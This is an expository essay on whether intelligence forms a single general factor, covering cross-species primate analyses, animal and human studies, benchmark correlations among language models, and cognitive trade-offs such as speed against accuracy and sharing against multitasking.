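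Across 62 species, all ten correlations between the five behaviours were positive, averaging about 0.60. A single component accounted for 65% of the variance, compared with the 20% expected if the behaviours were unrelated. The pattern remained without the great apes, so it did not depend on observers favouring our closest relatives.

Related species are not independent evidence, however. Chimpanzees and gorillas may both score highly because they inherited the same traits from one ancestor. Reader and colleagues therefore compared the changes along separate branches of the evolutionary tree. The component's share fell to 53%, which is still large. The species' scores also explained about a third of the variation in a separate measure of primates' performance in the laboratory.

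High general intelligence most likely evolved separately in capuchins, baboons, macaques and apes. Capuchins, South American monkeys that are less closely related to us than baboons are, score well above many of our nearer relatives. A single scale can therefore fit the primates reasonably well even though they evolved as a branching tree rather than in a single line.

The scale is rough and depends on which behaviours it includes. The five used here left out memory for places, for example, at which a specialised species might have excelled. Counting how often animals show a behaviour in the wild can also underrate species that are capable of it but have no use for it there. Rooks, for instance, use tools in captivity but apparently not in nature. *The lemur baseline* (2020) reports that lemurs did about as well as monkeys and apes, on average, on a broad set of physical and social tests.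 The sample was small, but on most single-scale accounts lemurs should have done clearly worse.

### Brain size and self-control

Brain size would be a convenient measure of intelligence because researchers can compare it across very different animals. *The evolution of self control* (MacLean et al., 2014) tested 567 animals from 36 species on two simple problems. In one, an animal repeatedly found food in the same place, then watched the experimenter move it, and passed if it searched in the new place. In the other, the animal learned to reach food through the open end of an opaque tube. The experimenter then switched to a transparent tube, and an animal that reached straight for the visible food bumped into the side.

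Absolute brain volume predicted a species' success better than anything else the researchers examined, including brain volume adjusted for body size. This supports a single scale less than it seems to, because the sample consisted mostly of primates and other mammals. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* (2016) later reported that these birds matched the great apes on a similar task despite having far smaller brains.

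A reanalysis in *Self-control has a social role in primates* (2025) found that brain size and success were significantly related only among monkeys and apes, which were also the only animals that beat chance on the problem with the moved food. The lack of a significant relationship in other animals is weak evidence that none exists, since the test on birds used only three species, but it leaves little support for a rule that covers all mammals and birds.

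Researchers also disagree about what the two problems measure. *The comparative science of “self-control”* (2015) argues that the problems provide no insight into how self-control evolved. Self-control often means giving up a small reward now for a larger one later, whereas the tube only requires an animal to stop itself from reaching. Parrots are good at waiting for larger rewards but have done badly with the tube, and *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* (2017) asks whether their poor results reflect their ability or a flaw in the task.

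Within primates, brain size still predicts test performance fairly well. *Short-term memory, attentional control and brain size in primates* (2024) used memory tests from 41 species and found that those with larger brains tended to do better. The relationship grew stronger as the researchers removed species with few tested animals, which we would expect if small samples added noise. In a smaller set of species, the size of the brain regions thought to handle short-term memory predicted success no better than the size of the whole brain. The researchers interpret this as a sign of general ability, but a single kind of test cannot show that the same species would do well at others.

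Some researchers have lost interest in ranking. *Selection shapes diverse animal minds* (2025), an overview of recent work, describes a field that is giving up the search for a hierarchy from basic to complex minds and treating each lineage as its own endpoint. *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* (2025) adds that old questions, such as whether animals recall past events or understand what others are thinking, still have no widely accepted answers. Researchers cannot rank species by an ability if they cannot agree on which species have it. But losing interest in ranking does not refute the primate results, and anyone who rejects a general factor still has to explain them.

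### Clever species and clever individuals

A general factor across species is different from a general factor across the members of one species, and either can exist without the other. If three species average 10 and 10, 50 and 50, and 90 and 90 on memory and tool use, the averages correlate perfectly. Yet within each species, individuals with better memories may be no better than others with tools. Conversely, one species might average 80 for memory and 20 for tool use, and another 20 and 80, while in both species the animals with the best memories are also the best with tools.

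Reader and colleagues warn that their result, found by comparing species, may have a different cause from human g, which is found by comparing people. Finding a general factor among individual animals would make it more likely that the two have something in common.

Researchers have reported such factors in mice, dogs, some birds and some primates. *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* (2018) reports that they typically account for around 40% of the variation in performance, similar to Carroll's figure for humans. In *General Intelligence in Another Primate* (2009), Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues gave a broad set of tasks to cotton-top tamarins, which are small South American monkeys. Individuals that did well on some tasks tended to do well on others. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* (2024) extends the search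 to pigeons, whose brains are well understood, so that researchers can eventually test the causes of a general factor by experiment.

Many of these studies are too small to be convincing. *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems* (2019) notes that they often tested fewer than 20 animals. Three studies each reported 15 correlations, of which 8, 6 and 12 were below 0.25. If six tests had nothing in common, the first component would still account for about 17% of the variance in a very large sample. With only 20 animals, accidental correlations would usually raise that to around 30%, so a reported 40% is much weaker evidence of a common factor than it seems.

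Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020) argue in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?* that research on animals still relies mostly on methods that compress many scores into a few factors, and that these methods can mislead when misapplied. They also reanalysed data on related animals with a method that keeps abilities separate, and found genetic links between them that compression would have hidden. A single score can therefore miss some of the connections between abilities.

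*A Modular Mind?* (2012) reports that when Esther Herrmann and her colleagues looked at individual chimpanzees on 15 physical and social tasks, a single general factor was not enough to explain the differences between them. The same paper describes a comparison of macaques and baboons in which the species differed on particular kinds of task but not in overall ability. That comparison is hard to reconcile with Deaner's result, though his data covered many more kinds of primate, and two fairly similar species may differ mainly in particular skills.

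Burkart and colleagues (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, reviewed both kinds of evidence and judged it consistent with general intelligence in rodents and primates. They also warned that a statistical factor alone does not establish general intelligence, and proposed further tests. For instance, a factor found in laboratory tasks should predict how well animals cope with new problems elsewhere. *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition* (2024) likewise describes the common factor in dogs as only a statistical construct until researchers have validated it.

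### Children and apes

In a more famous comparison, published in 2007, Herrmann and her colleagues gave chimpanzees, orangutans and children aged two and a half the same tests of physical and social reasoning. The chimpanzees, whose average age was ten, did about as well as the children on the physical tests, but the children did better than both kinds of ape on the social tests.

If humans simply had more general intelligence, children should have been ahead on both the physical and the social tests. Herrmann and her colleagues preferred the cultural intelligence hypothesis, which is that humans evolved special skills for learning from other people. These skills let a child acquire language, arithmetic and the use of tools without inventing them.

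The social tests may have favoured the children because they were dealing with their own species. A child naturally follows a human's pointing finger to hidden food, but chimpanzees compete with each other for food and rarely have reason to expect such help. Bräuer and colleagues therefore think the task reveals little about an ape's social intelligence. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (2020) reports that ravens did about as well as the apes on a comparable set of tests, although their ancestors separated from ours more than 300 million years ago. Either ravens are remarkably intelligent, or these tests miss much of what separates one species from another, or both.

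The toddlers tied on physical tests with chimpanzees old enough to have learned a great deal. A ten-year-old child would do far better on many physical problems. Culture could explain that, since the child has been taught for years, but so could a general ability that matures more slowly in humans. Testing children at one age cannot separate these explanations.

General ability and social learning may be compatible explanations of how species differ in intelligence. Burkart and colleagues favour a version of the cultural hypothesis in which young animals develop their general abilities partly through what they learn from others. A small early advantage in learning from people could then grow into a large advantage in almost everything. The difference in ability between a human and a chimpanzee would depend on when we measured it and on who had raised the human.

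## Do the abilities of AI systems rise and fall together?

Researchers who compare animals often have only a few dozen to test, while AI researchers have thousands of language models (programs trained to predict text) and can give each one any number of tests. These tests, called benchmarks, are fixed sets of problems, such as school mathematics or programming exercises, and are usually scored from 0 to 100%.

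Researchers look for a general factor in AI models as psychologists do in people. They collect each model's score on each benchmark, correlate the benchmarks, and extract the main factor. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* does this for 19 models and five benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, programming, graduate-level science and two levels of mathematics. With the benchmarks rescaled to equal variance, the main factor, here the first component, accounted for 90% of the total variance. It weighted the five benchmarks almost equally, so a model's position on this factor is close to the model's average score.

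### From three factors to one

The first study of this kind, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), analysed models from the time of GPT-3 and found separate factors for comprehension, reasoning and predicting the next word. It concluded that the models' abilities were "not monolithic". However, the three factors correlated at between 0.22 and 0.51, so there could be a weaker general factor above them, as in Carroll's hierarchy of human abilities.

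Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, started with 3,862 models and removed near-copies, leaving 591. They found a strong general factor and a smaller one for knowledge and reading, but the data did not separate the four broad abilities they had expected from human psychology. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people.

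Part of that difference comes from the reliability of the tests. A typical test in the study had a reliability of 0.97, while Ilić and Gignac put the reliability of human subtests in practice at 0.75 to 0.80. If the models' tests had been that unreliable, a correlation of 0.73 would have dropped to about 0.58. That is within the range for the verbal parts of a standard human intelligence test, which are a fairer comparison because none of the models' 12 tests was spatial.

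*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) examined 21 families of models, each a set of models that one developer trained in a similar way at different sizes. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor was enough to account for models' scores on ten widely used benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) used the 19 parts of one difficult benchmark, which range from detecting sarcasm to keeping track of shuffled objects.

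| Analysis | Models | Tests | Variance on the largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 33%, followed by 31% and 17% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 65.6% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | nearly 80% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% of the variance that the tests share |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | 90% |

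These percentages are not strictly comparable. Burnell and colleagues used a method that spreads the variance over several factors, so their 33% does not show that the general factor was weaker in 2023. Kearns's figure excludes the variance unique to each test. Still, most of the figures are well above Carroll's 40% for people, and the correlations are nearly all positive. Language models therefore have general intelligence if a positive manifold is enough for it.

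It may also mean that the tests are too similar. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* interprets its 75% figure partly as a warning that many benchmarks measure the same thing.

### One number for every model

Benchmarks soon become too easy, so old and new models have often taken different ones. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index, that gets around this. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which is only about a fifth of all the possible pairings. They assumed that every score follows one formula:

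score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. When C equals D, the model scores 50%. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores. Two models that never took the same benchmark can then be compared through other models whose scores link their benchmarks.

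The fit gave OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 (2025) a capability of 2.65. On an easy benchmark with a difficulty of 0 and α of 1, the formula predicts scores of 83% for GPT-4 and 93% for GPT-5. On an imaginary hard benchmark with a difficulty of 3 and α of 4, it predicts 0.4% and 20%. The same gap in capability therefore produces a modest improvement on the easy benchmark and a roughly fifty-fold improvement on the hard one.

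The numbers are partly a convention. Adding 10 to every C and D would leave all the predictions unchanged, and so would doubling every C and D while halving every α. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It treats the result as an interval scale, on which a ten-point gain means the same at any level. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that the size of the intervals comes from the modelling assumptions, as it does with IQ. The objection is correct, because a different S-shaped curve could keep the models in the same order but space them differently.

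Epoch AI also states that the index has no maximum. This comes from the formula, which converts scores that stop at 100% into a number with no upper limit, just as converting probabilities to odds does.

### What the single number misses

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number cannot fully capture what a model can do. They used a single number because it was the simplest option and they wanted to see whether it would work. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, their formula accounted for 81% of the variation on average. The formula was less accurate on a programming benchmark, where Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On a benchmark that required interpreting images, Gemini models scored higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower.

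Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for a pattern in such exceptions. The analysis covers benchmarks created since 2023, including tests of vision and computer use. Its first component accounts for about half of the variance in scores, much less than in the studies with narrower sets of tests. Epoch had to estimate many missing scores, so this figure is approximate.

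A second, much weaker component separates models that are good at carrying out long tasks on a computer from models that are good at vision and very hard mathematics. The five models at one end are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which fits the company's focus on programming, and the five at the other are all OpenAI's. But the component is only borderline significant, and it may not describe current models, because all ten came out in 2024 or 2025.

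*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* also removes the first component, the general factor, from the scores on its five benchmarks. Seven of the ten remaining correlations are negative, with an average of −0.24, which the paper interprets as hidden specialisation. Most of this result follows from arithmetic, because the component is nearly a plain average, so each model's remaining scores must add up to about zero. Five equally variable quantities that always add up to zero have an average correlation of exactly −0.25.

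Hard mathematics still correlates with graduate-level science (0.59), and school arithmetic still correlates with programming (0.53). This suggests two groups of abilities, although 19 models are too few to be sure.

### Better models are better at everything

A general factor in people could have several causes, and AI adds some that psychologists don't face. Developers design each model to beat earlier ones, train it on much of the same internet text as their competitors use, and know which benchmarks it will be tested on. A model from 2025 will outscore one from 2019 on nearly every benchmark. Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* reports a median correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks and warns that a wide range of release dates raises such figures.

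*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* tests how much of the factor is due to time. Release date accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variation in scores on each of the five benchmarks. Removing a straight-line trend over time reduced the first component's share of the variation from 90% to 77%. Models that score above the trend on one benchmark therefore tend to do so on others. But this could be because the companies with the most money can afford to be ahead at everything.

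The evidence for the fall in the paper's title is less convincing. On a set of four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released after September 2024. The paper suggests that models trained to reason step by step had added a second dimension. But the later group has only four models, and with four models and four completely unrelated tests, the first component would typically account for roughly 60% of the variance. Models released close together also differ less, which weakens correlations just as testing only very able people does. With all the models included, the first component never fell below 90% on these benchmarks.

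Epoch describes two worlds that would produce the same table of scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well a model does at unrelated tasks, so improving it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, abilities are separate and developers have to work on each one, which they do because customers want all of them and the developers have the money.

Both have happened. AlphaGo was superhuman at the board game Go and could do nothing else. Language models later beat specialised programs at many tasks by learning to predict ordinary web text. Epoch considers the second component weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's work on programming did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. It finds developers' heavy spending on specialised training data stronger evidence.

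A better test would be to give models an unusual task that nobody trained them for and see whether the general factor predicts their results. Outsiders cannot easily do this because they do not know what the training data contained.

### Does compute play the part of g?

Some people think that compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, is AI's equivalent of g. A model trained with more compute tends to do better at everything, much as a person with a higher g does.

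Ruan and colleagues provide the best evidence for this. They found that within each model family, every tenfold increase in compute raised scores on the first component by about the same amount. Developers can decide how much compute to use, so compute is easier to establish as a cause of these scores than anything proposed as a cause of human g.

But model families differed in how much ability they got from the same compute, so we can't rank models from different families by compute alone. More compute also improves only the abilities that a model's training and design allow. A model that accepts only text can't pass a vision test, however much compute is used, and more training on Go would not have taught AlphaGo to write. AI systems can also differ far more in design than human brains do.

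In Kearns's data, model size is associated with about half of what the 19 tasks have in common. The average correlation between the tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after controlling for the models' number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. If size were the only common cause, the correlation would have fallen to about zero. It fell by only a quarter, but that is roughly what we would expect if size accounted for 31% of the variation on each task, and 0.31 is about half of 0.64.

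Compute may account for more than half, because it depends on the amount of training text as well as the number of parameters. A small model can use more compute than a larger one if it is trained on enough text.

Kearns goes further and argues that the general factor is best explained as a stand-in for size. When size was added to the statistical model, the dominant factor split into two large ones, with 41% and 36% of the shared variance, and a smaller one with 14%. But a version without size produced almost the same three factors, with 41%, 37% and 14%. Its only change from the original analysis was to assume that scores rise with ability along an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. The split therefore seems to come from the curve rather than from size, and the apparent number of abilities can easily change with a technical choice.

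Compute is therefore a common cause of gains across abilities, but it is a resource, not an ability. Similarly, a bigger budget might raise a school's results in every subject without being a kind of intelligence.

### Jagged abilities

People who use AI systems often describe them as jagged, meaning superhuman at some tasks and below human level at others. This may seem to contradict a strong general factor, but the two are compatible. Suppose that four models take three tests, scored so that a typical person gets 100:

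| Model | Knowledge | Programming | Long-term memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| B | 120 | 120 | 10 |
| C | 140 | 100 | 30 |
| D | 160 | 140 | 40 |

The correlations between the tests are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.4, and the first component accounts for 78% of the variance, about as much as in the real studies. Model D scores highest on every test, but it is 60 points above a typical person in knowledge and 60 points below in memory.

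Adding 60 to every model's memory score would bring model D to human level without changing the correlations or the 78%, just as a rise in everyone's vocabulary would leave human g unchanged. A high score on the general factor means only that a model is generally better than other models. To compare it with people, we have to test people too.

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a definition of artificial general intelligence based on the hierarchy of broad abilities that psychologists have found in people. As *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* describes it, an AI qualifies if it matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. A model could therefore be the best in the world on average and still not qualify because it lacked one of those abilities.

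Gaps in ability can also appear between nearly identical tasks. Kearns cites studies from 2024 and 2025 in which rewording questions, or changing the names in arithmetic problems, drastically changed models' scores. A person who can solve an arithmetic problem about Mary can usually solve the same problem about John. So a model's benchmark score may not show the ability we would infer from the same score in a person.

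### Generality without a single capacity

In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue that we can evaluate AI systems without deciding whether intelligence is a single real thing. They separate three assumptions that people often make together. Generality means that a system should do well at a wide range of tasks. Stability means that a fixed set of tasks is enough to measure this. Realism means that some real capacity called intelligence explains the results. They think evaluation needs only generality, and they define a model's generality as its expected performance on a task drawn at random from those it may face.

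Dhar and colleagues illustrate this with three engineers who each build a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. The first tries to make it good at all three. The second assumes that testing handball and badminton is enough, and builds a robot that fails at polo. The third tries to build "athletic intelligence" into the robot, but they claim that no such quantity could meet the conflicting demands of the three sports.

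The last claim is too strong, because they allow athletic intelligence to be a list of numbers, and the list could contain one number for each sport. But the example shows that someone can aim for a good all-round robot without believing in athletic intelligence.

Dhar and colleagues also point out that an average can hide important differences, since one model may fail only at hard tasks and another at easy ones. They therefore propose a second measure of generality, which is higher when a model's successes are concentrated within a narrow range of difficulty. But by their formula, a model that solves every task up to difficulty 1 and none beyond it gets a generality of about 3.5, while a model that solves every task up to difficulty 4 gets about 0.4, even though it can do everything the first can and much more. Their simpler definition avoids this problem, although it requires someone to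 decide how often each task should come up.

The best reason to keep a single capability number is that it can predict results it was not built from. Ho and colleagues found that their number accounted for 85% of the variation in a separate measure, the logarithm of the length of task a model can complete, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks. Newer models do better on both measures, so some of the agreement reflects progress over time.

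But even perfect predictions would not require realism about intelligence. Like height, the number could be a useful summary of many separate parts.

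## Must a mind lose one ability to gain another?

We cannot tell from correlations between abilities in existing minds whether a better design could improve every ability at once, or whether one ability can eventually grow only if another shrinks. Kevin Kelly believes the second, because of the engineer's rule that you cannot optimise everything at once. In an essay on his website, The Technium, he supports this by comparing minds to tools and machines. A Swiss-army knife does many jobs, none of them very well. Industrial machines as a class run faster, lift more and cut more precisely than people, but no single machine beats an average person at everything.

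A stronger version of this argument starts from the fact that every mind has limited matter, energy and time, and that some features that help with one task interfere with another. Once a designer has made every improvement that doesn't weaken another ability, any further gain in one ability must reduce some other ability. Designs that have reached this point form the Pareto frontier. Moving from one of these designs to another always improves some abilities and weakens others, so no single direction along the frontier counts as "smarter".

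Evolution gives the argument some support. In 1999 neuroscientists improved the memory of mice by making their brains produce more of one part of a receptor. If such a small change is enough, we might expect wild mice to have it already, unless it has a drawback that the researchers missed. Similarly, wider hips would make childbirth safer, but the usual explanation for why women do not have them is that they would make walking less efficient.

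Studies of drugs that sharpen attention also suggest that sharper attention does not always improve performance. Randall, Shneerson and File found in 2005 that modafinil, which keeps people alert, improved performance only in volunteers with lower IQs. In a 2009 study of a word-association task, amphetamines helped people who did badly without them and hurt people who did well.

Picking berries shows how extra focus can hurt. Suppose that after t minutes a person has picked a share 1 − e^(−0.6t) of the berries on a bush, and that the next bush is five minutes' walk away. Counting the walk, leaving each bush after one minute yields 0.075 bushes' worth of berries per minute, leaving after three yields 0.104, and leaving after ten yields 0.067. A drug that makes people persist for longer would help those who leave too early and harm those who already leave at the right time. The ability involved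 is knowing when to leave, and persistence is only a setting. Nothing in the example suggests that a person could be too good at knowing when to leave.

*Basic Functional Trade-offs in Cognition* (Del Giudice and Crespi, 2018) argues that trade-offs affect every system with a function, natural or artificial. It describes four desirable properties: performance (producing the right output), efficiency (using little time, energy or machinery), robustness (coping with noise and damage) and flexibility (handling a wide range of inputs). Improving a system in one respect typically makes it worse in another.

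### Speed against accuracy

An animal that hears a rustle in the grass has to decide whether a predator made it. Suppose each look gives the right answer 60% of the time, the looks are independent, and the animal goes with the majority. It will be right 68% of the time after five looks, 85% after 25 and 98% after 101. Every look takes time, so the animal has to trade accuracy against speed. Del Giudice and Crespi report that foraging animals often search more slowly and carefully when they notice signs of danger.

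An animal that can look faster still has to choose between speed and accuracy, but the trade-off is much less severe. If it takes 25 looks in the time its neighbour takes five, it is right 85% of the time and the neighbour 68%. If it stops after 15 looks, it is right 79% of the time and still finishes first, so it beats its neighbour on both speed and accuracy.

### Stability against plasticity

A mind that learns must adjust to real changes in the world without overreacting to chance events. Suppose a bird estimates how much food a pond provides, and moves the estimate part of the way towards each new observation. If the estimate moves 10% of the way, one freak result has little effect, but after a real change the bird needs 22 observations to close nine-tenths of the gap. If it moves 50% of the way, four observations are enough, but one freak result can pull the estimate halfway to a wrong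 value.

Musslick and Cohen, in *Rationalizing constraints on the capacity for cognitive control*, describe a similar conflict between concentrating on one task and switching to another. When someone concentrates hard on an equation, the brain activity behind that task persists, which makes it harder to switch to a ringing phone. They suggest that people cannot concentrate more intensely because they need to be able to switch.

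Long training in one skill may also make a person less flexible. Del Giudice and Crespi cite a study in which London taxi drivers, who memorise the layout of the city, were worse than bus drivers at learning new spatial information. The taxi drivers had more tissue in one part of the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, and less in another. Comparing two occupations cannot prove that the training caused the difference, but a trade-off would explain it.

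Artificial neural networks can abruptly lose an old skill while learning a new one, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A network stores what it has learned in numbers called weights, and many tasks rely on the same weights. For example, a tiny network might have two inputs and two weights, and add the inputs after multiplying each by its weight. Task A is to answer 2 when the inputs are 1 and 1, and task B is to answer 3 when they are 1 and 0. With both weights at 1, the network solves task A. Training it on task B alone raises the first weight to 3 and leaves the second unchanged, because the second input is 0. The network now solves task B but answers 4 instead of 2 on task A.

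But weights of 3 and −1 would solve both tasks, and training that alternated between the tasks would find them. The network forgot task A because it learned the tasks one after the other, even though it had the capacity for both. A real trade-off would appear with enough additional tasks, since two weights generally cannot satisfy three unrelated constraints.

### Sharing against multitasking

People can walk and talk at the same time, but cannot do a calculation while planning a shopping list. Jonathan Cohen, Sebastian Musslick and their colleagues attribute this limit to shared representations, whereas the traditional explanation is that the brain has one central processor that handles demanding tasks in turn. A representation is a pattern of activity that stands for something, such as the colour of an object.

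*Efficiency of learning vs. processing* (Sagiv, Musslick and colleagues, 2020) compares two ways to build a network. Suppose the network sees objects that vary in colour, shape and texture, and can respond by speaking, typing or pointing. That makes nine tasks, such as naming the colour or pointing according to the shape. One design has a representation for each of the three features and uses it for every response, while the other has a separate representation for each of the nine tasks.

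The sharing design learns faster, because practice at naming colours also improves the representation it needs for pointing according to colour. But its colour representation is connected to pointing as well as to speech, so when it has to name an object's colour and point according to its shape at the same time, the pointing hand gets signals about both colour and shape. It therefore has to do the tasks one after the other, while the separate design can do them together.

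Sagiv and colleagues work out when sharing is worth this delay. Suppose each trial sets two tasks. Every correct answer earns 1 point, but answering the second task late costs C points. If the network expects S successes per task with shared representations and P with separate ones, the two designs earn the same when

S × (2 − C) = P × 2

Suppose a learner masters the tasks after 200 trials with sharing and 600 with separation, with no successes before then. Over 1,000 trials, S is 800 and P is 400, so sharing is better unless the delay eliminates the entire reward for the second task (C = 1), in which case the designs break even. Over 10,000 trials, S is 9,800 and P is 9,400, and sharing is better only if C is below about 0.08. A learner with plenty of time should therefore accept separation's slow start. Sagiv and colleagues found that under a wide range of conditions their simulated agent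 gave up this long-run advantage for quicker rewards.

Sagiv and colleagues cite work showing that even modest overlap between representations drastically limits how many tasks a network can do at once, and that the network's size hardly affects this limit. *A Graph-Theoretic Approach to Multitasking* (2016) establishes a similar trade-off for every sufficiently dense network, although some sparser networks multitask well.

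Extra resources can still help if they are used to separate the tasks. Musslick and Cohen report that practising two tasks together can reduce or even eliminate the interference between them, and that separation of the brain's representations predicts the improvement. *Navigating the Trade-Off between Multi-Task Learning and Learning to Multitask* (2020) found the same trade-off in deep networks and proposed an algorithm that adjusts the amount of sharing during training. A computer can remove the interference more easily by running two copies of a network, one for each task, though this doubles the computation.

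### A chimpanzee's memory for numbers

The best-known example of a supposed trade-off between human abilities comes from a chimpanzee called Ayumu. *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (Inoue and Matsuzawa, 2007) describes an experiment in which six chimpanzees, including Ayumu, learned to touch the numerals 1 to 9 in order on a screen. In the main test, five numerals appeared briefly in random places before white squares covered them, and the animal had to touch the squares in the order of the hidden numerals. Random guessing would succeed once in 120 attempts on average.

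The researchers compared Ayumu and his mother, Ai, with nine university students. Ai and the students became less accurate as the display time fell from 650 to 430 to 210 milliseconds, but Ayumu's accuracy barely changed. At 210 milliseconds, which is too short to move the eyes around the screen, he got about 79% of trials right, far more than any of the students.

Matsuzawa proposed that our ancestors had this kind of memory too, and lost it as their brains made room for language. The 2007 paper compares Ayumu's skill to eidetic imagery, the ability to hold a detailed image of a scene in mind. It describes this ability as fairly common in children and rarer later in life. That decline would fit a trade-off with language, but many other things change as children grow up.

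The comparison was unfair. Roberts and Quillinan point out in *The Chimp Challenge* that Ayumu had 500 trials and each student had 50. He had also practised easier versions of the task. In *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, Silberberg and Kearns (2009) gave two people practice, and they matched Ayumu's accuracy. Collins retracts his earlier enthusiasm for the result in a blog post, *Humans 1, Chimps 0*, where he quotes Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson making the same objection about practice in *Science* in 2010. In Cook and Wilson's experiment, two trained students did substantially better than Ayumu.

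Two people are a small sample, but enough to show that human brains can still do the task. Chimpanzees might learn it more easily, but these experiments don't show whether they do. Even a clear advantage for chimpanzees would not prove that language had displaced visual memory in humans, unless the two abilities competed for brain tissue or some other shared resource.

Other tests have found a smaller difference between chimpanzees and humans. The Conversation's *Chimpanzees' working memory is remarkably similar to our own* describes an experiment in which chimpanzees had to remember which boxes they had already chosen. The best performers remembered at least four items, and one young chimpanzee remembered more than seven. Scores on number tasks can reflect skill at ordering numerals as well as memory. In *Sequence Order in the Range 1 to 19 by Chimpanzees*, the animals did worse as the number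 of numerals increased, even when all of them stayed visible.

### What a bigger budget can buy

All the mechanisms above involve a limited resource, such as time or separate pathways. Suppose there are two tasks, and skill at each is the square root of the share of the resource devoted to it. A specialist who devotes everything to one task scores 1 on that task and 0 on the other. A generalist who splits the resource evenly scores √0.5, or about 0.71, on both.

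Both designs are on the Pareto frontier for a budget of 1. Moving a tenth of the generalist's budget from the second task to the first raises the first score by 0.067 and lowers the second by 0.075. But with a budget of 2, a generalist that splits it evenly scores 1 on both tasks. It ties with each budget-1 specialist on the specialist's own task and scores much higher on the other, so it dominates both specialists.

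Kelly can fairly reply that a specialist with a budget of 2 would score 1.41 on its own task. If everyone has the same resources, a generalist cannot match every specialist. But people who worry about machines smarter than humans are asking whether a machine with far more resources could outperform a human brain, which runs on a fixed and rather small budget. In this example, matching a thousand specialists in a thousand different tasks takes a thousand times the budget of one, which is large but logically possible.

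In the example, the two scores on the frontier always satisfy

(first score)² + (second score)² = budget

On a graph, this is a quarter of a circle, and a bigger budget gives a bigger circle. Moving along the curve trades one ability for the other, but moving outwards to a bigger circle can improve both. One mind can therefore be better than another at both abilities, even though each mind faces a trade-off between them.

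However, a mind with more resources is not always better at everything. A specialist with a budget of 2 scores 1.41 on the first task and 0 on the second, while a generalist with a budget of 1 scores 0.71 on each. Neither is better at both tasks, even though the specialist has twice the budget. Trade-offs are therefore good evidence that we can't rank every possible mind on one line, but they give us little reason to doubt that a machine could beat us at everything.

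The argument also assumes that the minds have reached the frontier. A mind that falls short of it can improve at one task without getting worse at any other. Del Giudice and Crespi note that engineers can sometimes make a system more robust by rearranging its existing parts, with no added drawbacks. We have no general way to tell how far an actual brain or program is from the best its resources allow.

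### Trade-offs and positive correlations

Abilities can compete within every person and still correlate positively across people, if some people have more resources to divide than others. The positive manifold therefore doesn't rule out competition between human abilities. For example, two people might each have 1 unit of resources and two others 4 units each. In each pair, one person spends 60% on the first task and 40% on the second, and the other does the reverse. If scores equal the resources spent, scores on the two tasks correlate at about 0.74 across the four people.

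| Budget | Share spent on the first task | First task | Second task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 40% | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 60% | 1.55 | 1.26 |
| 4 | 40% | 1.26 | 1.55 |

Among people with the same budget, those who score higher on one task score lower on the other. But across all four people, the correlation between the two scores is about +0.81.

Del Giudice and Crespi give a possible example from the brain. More accurate signals between neurons generally require more energy, yet people with higher IQs tend to use less energy on mental tasks, especially easy ones. They may have better-insulated nerve fibres, which carry signals more accurately while using less energy. Researchers would have to compare people with equally good fibres to see the trade-off between accuracy and energy.

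Positive correlations therefore do not rule out trade-offs. They do show that differences in scores on ordinary mental tests depend more on how much of some general resource people have, whatever it is, than on how they divide it.

### Limits that evolution faced

*The Wisdom of Nature* (2009), by Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg, argues that anyone who wants to enhance human abilities should first explain why evolution has not already done so. One possible explanation is that conditions have changed. According to Del Giudice and Crespi, the brain uses about 20% of an adult's resting energy and up to 65% of a child's, and the danger of food shortages seems to have limited brain size in mammals. A brain that used more energy would be much less risky where food is plentiful.

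Bostrom and Sandberg also point out that evolution selects for surviving offspring, which may not be what we want from a mind. Skill at mathematics, for example, could have had little effect on how many children people had. And evolution cannot reach some good designs, because every route to them passes through worse ones.

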